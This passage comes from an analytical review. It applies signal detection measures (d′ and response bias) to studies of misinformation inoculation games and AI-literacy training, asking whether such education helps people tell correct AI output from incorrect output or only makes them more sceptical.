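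The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. The 2023 reanalysis covered only games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos, such as the five about common manipulation techniques in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). Videos may raise suspicion less than games do, but Simchon and colleagues report no shift in bias for games either.

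The choice of headlines may matter more. Seabrooke and colleagues list two experiments that each tested Bad News with two sets of headlines. In both, players became significantly more suspicious of one set but not of the other. Two analyses that included different headlines could therefore reach different conclusions about suspicion, even if the game affected people in the same way.

The two sides may also differ over what counts as a correct rating. Go Viral! players rated how manipulative headlines were, and a true headline can use manipulative language. When players rated such a headline as manipulative, the reanalysis counted this as an error, although the game may have taught them to do it.

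Other syntheses have not resolved the question. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concludes that inoculation improves discernment, or how well people tell credible from misleading information. But only 12 of the studies reported discernment, while 31 reported ratings of misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues also point out that in the studies this synthesis shares with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news.

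*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combines data from 30 experiments, supports the critics. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for accurate judgments did make them better at telling true from false, without changing their overall tendency to call information false. Some errors in these studies may therefore reflect a lack of effort instead of a lack of skill.

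Only 2,711 of the 30,530 people in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* had inoculation training alone. The researchers converted ratings into true-or-false judgments, and where a scale had a midpoint, they excluded people who had used it. Overall, the analysis left out more than a quarter of participants. Excluding people who used the midpoint could distort the results, because a game that makes someone unsure about a headline may move their rating there.

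Effect sizes need checking too. In a study of 516 Swedish school students, the average area rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call this gain negligible, based on an impossible effect size of 0.06 standard deviations. That figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.67, which is too large for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. If the scores varied about as much as in the 2019 study, the gain was about 0.2 standard deviations. The Swedish study had no control group, so the game may not have caused the gain.

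The discrimination results most likely reflect a slight improvement from inoculation games on some sets of headlines. It is still unclear whether the games also spread suspicion, because the analyses contradict each other. A joint study by the two sides, using a large new set of headlines that neither chose alone, would be more informative than another synthesis of the old experiments.

The dispute has already changed how some researchers analyse their data. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* added signal detection and equivalence tests because of the concern about bias. Its participants who had learned to think about accuracy were slightly better at recognising false statements that favoured delaying climate action. Their judgments of true statements stayed within the limits the researchers had set for "no meaningful change".

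### Practice with feedback

The game Bad News teaches people to recognise techniques used in fake news. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that this may not help much, because reliable news can use the same techniques. Reputable newspapers publish polarising stories, for example. The game also gives people little practice at recognising true news.

Another approach is to show people many true and false headlines, ask them to judge each one, and tell them whether they were right. They can learn what both kinds look like, including patterns they can't put into words. In a 2023 experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 282 people in the United States played Bad News, practised with feedback as a game, practised with feedback without the game, or had no training. All then took the same test.

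Seabrooke and colleagues report that discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that practice with feedback works better than Bad News. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 70 people, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

Later results are a little more encouraging. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which some players of Bad News also did feedback exercises. Discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations in this group and fell by 0.05 among people who only played the game. Suspicion, measured by B″D, rose in both groups, but by 0.16 standard deviations with feedback and 0.35 without it. In another experiment, which had no comparison group, discrimination rose by 0.19 standard deviations and people became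 slightly more willing to believe headlines. These gains are small, but they suggest that feedback can improve discrimination without adding as much suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues also cite better results for practice with feedback in recognising AI-generated images.

### What carries over to AI education

A test of AI education can have the same flaw as the 2019 study of Bad News. If the correct answers in the test are facts everyone knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, no lesson will make students reject them, so a lesson that only makes students more cautious will reduce acceptance of only the incorrect answers. Researchers can use a pilot study to check that untrained people have some doubts about the correct answers too.

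The lesson itself should also include correct output. Puppart and Aru's text warned students that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, but ChatGPT also sounds confident when it is right, so a student who treats confidence as a warning sign will reject correct answers too. To judge whether a sign is useful, teachers need to compare how often it appears in correct and incorrect answers.

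If reviews of AI education weight every participant equally, one very large study with a poor set of questions can outweigh all the others. The 2019 study had more than four times as many players as all the other rows in the reanalysis combined. A review should therefore report how many different questions and independent research groups its evidence comes from, as well as how many participants. It should also check which result each replication reproduced. Graham and colleagues replicated the fall in belief in false tweets, but their results for true tweets undermined the original interpretation.

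The results of the misinformation studies don't show whether AI education works. Misinformation may use emotional language or conspiracy theories, while a chatbot's wrong answers may have the same neutral tone as its correct ones. A lesson on AI errors therefore has to teach different signs, which may be easier or harder to learn.

The decision is also different because people in these studies rated headlines that had nothing to do with a task of their own. Someone using AI often has a question to answer and may already have an answer in mind, so their decision depends partly on how much they trust their own judgment. Headline studies don't collect a first answer that advice could change, so researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR from them. A student who rejects a chatbot's answer also still has to finish the assignment, while rejecting a headline has almost no consequences for the reader.

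## What AI education studies show when discrimination is examined

Few studies of AI education report how well people tell correct AI output from incorrect output, but others publish enough data to calculate it. A d′ or c marked "calculated" below comes from applying the signal detection formulas to a study's group averages, with correct AI advice as the signal.

### Lessons about how AI works

Puppart and Aru's text about ChatGPT is the lesson with the most complete published rates. It probably made students more cautious, but its effect on their discrimination is unclear. Other lessons have raised reliance. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the protocol for a study of programmers, describes a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which reading instructions that taught people about AI led them to delegate to the AI 14.1 percentage points more often.

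The protocol also reports that the AI improved people's performance on average, so there is little sign that it gave bad advice. When an AI is nearly always right, people will delegate more whether they have learned to judge it or only come to trust it more. Suppose a lesson makes a class with a d′ of 1 more willing to delegate, moving c from 0 to −1, but leaves d′ unchanged. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the students' share of right decisions will rise from 69% to 87%. We therefore can't tell from a higher delegation rate whether a lesson improved discrimination.

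The machine learning lessons in Chiang and Yin's 2022 experiment may have improved discrimination, but Haritz and colleagues don't report acceptance rates in their description of it, so their description doesn't show whether people also rejected more of the models' correct output.

### Tutorials that reveal an AI's mistakes

In a 2023 study of 249 people, He and colleagues tested a tutorial that revealed AI errors. In 2024, they tested a debugging exercise, and people relied on the AI less afterward.

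Seeing an AI's mistakes can teach people how often it is wrong and where it goes wrong. If a tutorial shows five errors on unrelated subjects, people learn mainly that errors happen, which moves their threshold by giving them a reason to accept less of everything. If all five errors are wrong dates and the tutorial also shows the AI getting other facts right, people learn to check dates, which could improve discrimination.

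If a debugging exercise taught people only that the system makes mistakes, we would expect them to rely on it less afterwards. People who learned where the system fails might also rely on it less overall, so the drop alone doesn't show which they learned. Even errors with a clear pattern can put people off an AI altogether, as von Felten and colleagues suspected of some of their participants.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

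Peters and Scharlau, at Paderborn University, tested whether telling people to distrust an AI improves their decisions. They had 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online each sort 216 images into two categories. Some participants sorted geometric shapes using rules about colour, curvature and proportions, while others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated.

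In a second session at least a day later, participants sorted images again, this time with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set the advice themselves so that it was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and finally 90% again.

The experiment compares a strong warning about the AI with a mild one. All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the other errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

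| | Instruction to distrust | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| c (calculated) | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| Images sorted correctly | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The instruction did not noticeably change discrimination or response bias. Judging by how much participants varied, the difference in d′ is uncertain by roughly 0.3 in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

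In the table, advice counts as accepted whenever a person's final answer matches it. This inflates d′, as described earlier. Participants sorted about two thirds of the images correctly without help, which alone would give a d′ of about 0.85. The two groups can still be compared because both scores are inflated in the same way.

The result is similar when counting only the images where the advice contradicted the person's answer from the first session. The group told to distrust the AI switched after 74.4% of the correct advice and 34.3% of the incorrect advice. The neutral group switched after 74.0% and 34.8%, respectively. The calculated d′ is 1.06 with the instruction and 1.04 without it. These figures are also flawed, because people may answer differently on another day for reasons unrelated to the advice.

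(Two of the paper's tables have the "yes" and "no" columns for switching the wrong way round, so people appear to prefer incorrect advice. A third table and the text have the right figures, and only those figures are compatible with the number of times people accepted advice.)

Peters and Scharlau measured how much the advice improved each person's d′ for sorting the images. It rose by 0.85 with the instruction to distrust and by 0.89 with the neutral one, and the uncertainty intervals for these gains overlap. The paper's abstract says that the instruction to distrust worsened performance, but its discussion more accurately reports no change and a small tendency to worsen. The instruction appeared to help in only one of the project's four smaller experiments, which comprised one in the laboratory and one online for each kind of image.

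Peters and Scharlau split the results by the accuracy of the advice. When the advice was right, the group told to distrust the AI gained 0.13 less d′ than the neutral group, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. When the advice was wrong, the instruction seemed to protect people slightly, by 0.07, but that interval included zero. They describe the result as at most a small reduction in over-reliance, accompanied by more under-reliance.

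The paper's two results can be converted into a change in how people judged the advice. When the advice is right, sorting an image correctly means accepting the advice, so d′ for sorting is about 2z(H). When the advice is wrong, sorting correctly means rejecting it, so d′ is about −2z(F). Discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, z(H) − z(F), is therefore half the sum of the two values. The instruction changed it by about (−0.13 + 0.07)/2 = −0.03. By the same reasoning, c changed by about (0.13 + 0.07)/4 = 0.05. On the paper's figures, people became very slightly more cautious and discriminated about as well as before.

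More caution would not have helped these participants. The advice was right 80% of the time, so with a d′ of about 1.2, the best threshold for accepting it would have been a c of about −1.2. Both groups were already more reluctant to accept the advice than that. They sorted 79% of the images correctly, about the same as if they had accepted all the advice. The best threshold would have given them about 82%.

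The advice got worse in the middle of the session, which also tested whether experiencing an AI's errors teaches people to catch them. Peters and Scharlau had expected participants to do better after this phase than before it, but performance was about the same. Participants' self-reported trust fell during the phase and did not recover when the advice improved. A study that measured only trust would have found a lasting effect of the errors, even though performance returned to its earlier level.

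Trust was related to response bias, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. People who trusted the AI more gained more from correct advice (r = 0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (r = −0.39). The two correlations are similar in size, which suggests that these people accepted more advice of both kinds.

### A reminder under every answer

Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, before 216 decisions, and suggest that a warning shown throughout a task might work better. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reminder to verify the information appeared with every piece of advice.

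The experiment also altered the advice given to two other groups. One group saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and the other saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. These changes don't teach people about AI, but they show what an increase in caution alone might look like.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and treated advice as good if following it would improve that answer. People estimating the number of beans in a jar could follow the advice partway, so in the table, they count as following it if they moved more than halfway toward it.

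| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, advice only | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic, implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, advice only | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
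| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Jars, implied answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On the logic questions, all three groups followed bad advice less often than the group that saw only the advice. If only over-reliance had been reported, all three would have looked successful. But the people who saw highlighting also followed good advice much less often, so most of the change in that group came from greater caution.

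The reminder did better. People who saw it followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice, and their d′ was 0.44 higher. This is the most encouraging result for any warning considered here, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

In the jar task, the reminder made people follow less of both the correct and the incorrect advice and did not change d′. The logic result also comes from only two questions. Each group had about 175 disagreements, so the difference in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.3 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.0.

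Bo and colleagues do report a significant result for a different measure, the appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice that they follow. With the reminder, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = .04). That p-value seems to be one-sided, because the p-value for two groups that both followed 80% of good advice about the jars is .5, and a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. A two-sided p-value for the reminder would be about .08.

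The ratio can also rise when people merely become more cautious. In the earlier example, where a warning changed only response bias, the ratio doubles from 2.2 to 4.4.

Bo and colleagues' results for the jars depend on how following advice is defined. They tried three definitions: moving toward the advice at all, moving more than halfway, and adopting it almost entirely. As the definition gets stricter, the ratio for the group that saw only the advice rises from 1.07 to 1.32 and then 1.45, even though the people and their answers are the same. The calculated d′ rises from 0.30 to 0.56, then falls to 0.39.

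Confidence ratings offer some further support for the reminder. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only condition in which confidence rose significantly less after people followed bad advice than after they followed good advice, which suggests that some of them sensed when the advice was wrong. A test with many more questions could show whether the reminder prompts people to check answers in a way that helps them find errors.

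### Training people to recognise AI-generated images

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports the clearest gain in d′ of any study here, but for a different skill: telling whether images of people were real photographs or AI-generated. The 32 participants, all US government intelligence analysts, judged 40 images, took a 30-minute training session with an expert, and judged 40 more.

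The training taught the analysts visual signs of AI generation: anatomical errors such as malformed hands, waxy textures, objects that couldn't work, inconsistent shadows, and scenes that made no cultural sense. The analysts practised on new examples and were warned not to rely on any single sign.

The researchers treated an AI-generated image as the signal. After the training, d′ was 0.36 higher (p = .003). c was 0.12 lower, a shift toward calling more images AI-generated, but this change was not statistically significant (p = .230).

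The paper's main figures give a different impression, but they come from a coefficient that doesn't measure the effect of training. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall, mostly because the analysts became 14.2 points better at recognising real photographs. Accuracy on AI-generated images rose by only 4 points, which was not significant. If these figures did measure the effect of training, this training would be unusual, since earlier training of this kind tended to make people doubt real images.

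The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the reverse order. Let a and b be the accuracy of untrained analysts on sets A and B, and let t be the gain from training. The first group's accuracy then changes from a to b + t, a change of b − a + t. The second group's accuracy changes from b to a + t, a change of a − b + t.

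The paper takes the interaction between group and time as the training effect. This is the second group's change minus the first's:

(a − b + t) − (b − a + t) = 2(a − b)

The gain from training, t, cancels out, leaving twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Averaging the two changes gives an estimate of t, because the difference in difficulty cancels instead. The paper's published coefficients are enough to calculate this average.

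| | Reported gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Recalculated gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 9 points (3 to 15) | 5.5 points (2 to 9) |
| Real photographs | 14 points (1 to 28) | 3 points (−4 to 10) |
| AI-generated images | 4 points (−6 to 14) | 8 points (3 to 13) |

According to the recalculated figures, the analysts improved mainly at recognising AI-generated images, and it isn't clear that they improved on real ones. The recalculated accuracy rates imply a rise in d′ of about 0.38 and a change in c of about −0.11, close to the values the paper reports. If the reported gains of 14 and 4 points were right, c would have moved in the opposite direction.

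The paper also reports gains of 9.2 points for analysts with no experience in digital forensics, 5.4 points for those with less than a year and 2.0 points for those with more than a year. Each group made up about a third of the sample, so the overall gain should be about 5.5 points. The same error affects a reported gain of almost 40 points on portraits, which arose mostly because the portraits in one set were much easier than those in the other.

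The rise in d′ doesn't depend on the faulty coefficient, because the researchers calculated the rise by averaging over both groups. But some of it may come from practice, because the study had no untrained group.

The training session showed 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. This imbalance could teach people to expect AI-generated images, which would lower their threshold for calling an image fake. To counter this, the researchers chose real images with flaws that had ordinary causes, such as compression and poor focus, so that the analysts would learn that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

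The signal detection results suggest that any such shift was small, but they don't rule out a larger one. A p-value of .230 for a change of −0.12 implies a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.1, and the lower end would be a considerable shift toward suspicion. Testing the training with equal numbers of real and AI-generated images would show whether the imbalance matters.

Other training in recognising AI-generated images has had mixed effects. According to the same paper, training by Chen and colleagues (2025) raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5. Unless people had made almost no mistakes on real faces beforehand, this means they became both better at discriminating and more suspicious. The paper also cites work by Bray and colleagues in which a written checklist of signs, without example images or feedback, produced no significant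 improvement.

None of this shows that people have become better at judging AI advice. Recognising an AI-generated image means identifying its source, but someone reading a chatbot's answer already knows the source and needs to know whether the answer is correct. The chatbot's correct and incorrect answers are both AI-generated, so a perfect detector of AI output would score a d′ of 0 at telling them apart.

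The signs to look for also differ, as they do with misinformation, but teachers of AI education could borrow the method of showing many worked examples, including some with flaws that turn out to be harmless.

### Comparing people who already know more

Some studies measure what people know and look for a link with how they use AI. Nobody in them receives a lesson.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, studied how programmers with different levels of AI literacy respond to good and bad coding advice. The plan was for participants to write their own solution, see the AI's suggestion and then decide how far to follow it. The advice was bad because the AI couldn't see the column names in a data file and invented plausible ones. The journal BISE lists the project among its *Registered Reports*, which are studies whose plans reviewers approved before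 data collection.

People with higher AI literacy took less advice, both good and bad, but the difference was larger for bad advice. Part of the difference was therefore general caution, and they may also have been better at telling good advice from bad. Checking this by calculating d′ would require the share of good and bad suggestions that people at each level of literacy accepted.

The researchers controlled the quality of the advice but not people's AI literacy. Programmers who know a lot about AI may also have more programming experience, and an experienced programmer may spot an invented column name by checking the data file. Teaching a beginner how language models work would not give them that habit. It is also possible that people who are careful by nature both read more about AI and check its suggestions more thoroughly.

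In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) looked at knowledge of the subject as well as knowledge of AI. Fifty computing students rated their own programming knowledge, AI literacy and other traits, then worked through 14 Python programming problems with a chatbot. The chatbot's suggestions were correct for eight problems and deliberately flawed for six.

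Students who rated their programming knowledge higher rejected fewer correct suggestions (r = −0.44, p = .001). None of the traits measured beforehand correlated significantly with accepting flawed suggestions. AI literacy did not correlate significantly with either mistake.

If knowledgeable students had only been readier to accept suggestions, they should also have accepted more of the flawed ones. Pitts and colleagues found no significant correlation between knowledge and accepting flawed suggestions, but a correlation among 50 people has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so a smaller one could have gone undetected. Knowledgeable students also responded correctly to a larger share of all 14 suggestions (r = 0.37). But the test had more correct than flawed suggestions, so accepting everything would have scored 57% and rejecting everything 43%. General readiness to accept suggestions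 would therefore have raised this score a little too.

The paper reports only correlations, not average acceptance rates, so d′ and c can't be calculated. The correlations most likely mean that knowing how to program helps people judge code. If the same is true of other subjects, a history course might help students judge a chatbot's claims about history more than a lesson on AI would. To test this, researchers would have to teach the subject to some students and not others.

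Trust measured after the task correlated with accepting flawed suggestions (r = 0.44), but not significantly with rejecting correct ones. Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which trust leads students to accept errors and each unnoticed error adds to their trust. The correlation could also arise without trust affecting what students accepted, because students who couldn't see the errors would have had good reason to trust the chatbot afterward. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), a later paper from the same group, examines whether the link between trust and reliance depends on AI literacy. An answer would help identify who might benefit from a lesson, but it wouldn't show what the lesson would change.

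### The verdicts

The arrows below go from the comparison group, or the pre-training test, to the group that had the education. For the correlational studies, the table describes people with more knowledge.

| Study and education | Correct output | Incorrect output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: text about ChatGPT | Accepted 81% → 63% | Accepted 56% → 49% | Probably more caution; change in discrimination undecidable |
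| Pinski and colleagues: instructions about AI | Delegation up 14 points overall | Little sign of bad advice | Undecidable |
| Chiang and Yin: machine learning lessons | No rates in the description | No rates in the description | Undecidable from the description |
| He and colleagues: debugging exercise | Reliance fell overall | Reliance fell overall | Undecidable from the overall fall |
| Peters and Scharlau: instruction to distrust | Accepted 86% → 85% | Accepted 46% → 44% | No clear change in discrimination or bias |
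| Bo and colleagues: reminder, logic questions | Followed 66% → 71% | Followed 56% → 44% | Possibly better discrimination, from two questions |
| Bo and colleagues: reminder, jars | Followed 80% → 74% | Followed 61% → 53% | Probably bias shift only |
| *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*: visual signs | Not tested; real photographs recognised 3 points more often | Not tested; AI-generated images recognised 8 points more often | Better discrimination of images, though practice may contribute; no evidence about AI advice |
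| Leffrang and colleagues: no teaching | Took less good advice | Took even less bad advice | Linked to caution and perhaps discrimination; effect of teaching unknown |
| Pitts and colleagues: no teaching | Rejected fewer correct suggestions | No significant link | Undecidable; effect of teaching unknown |
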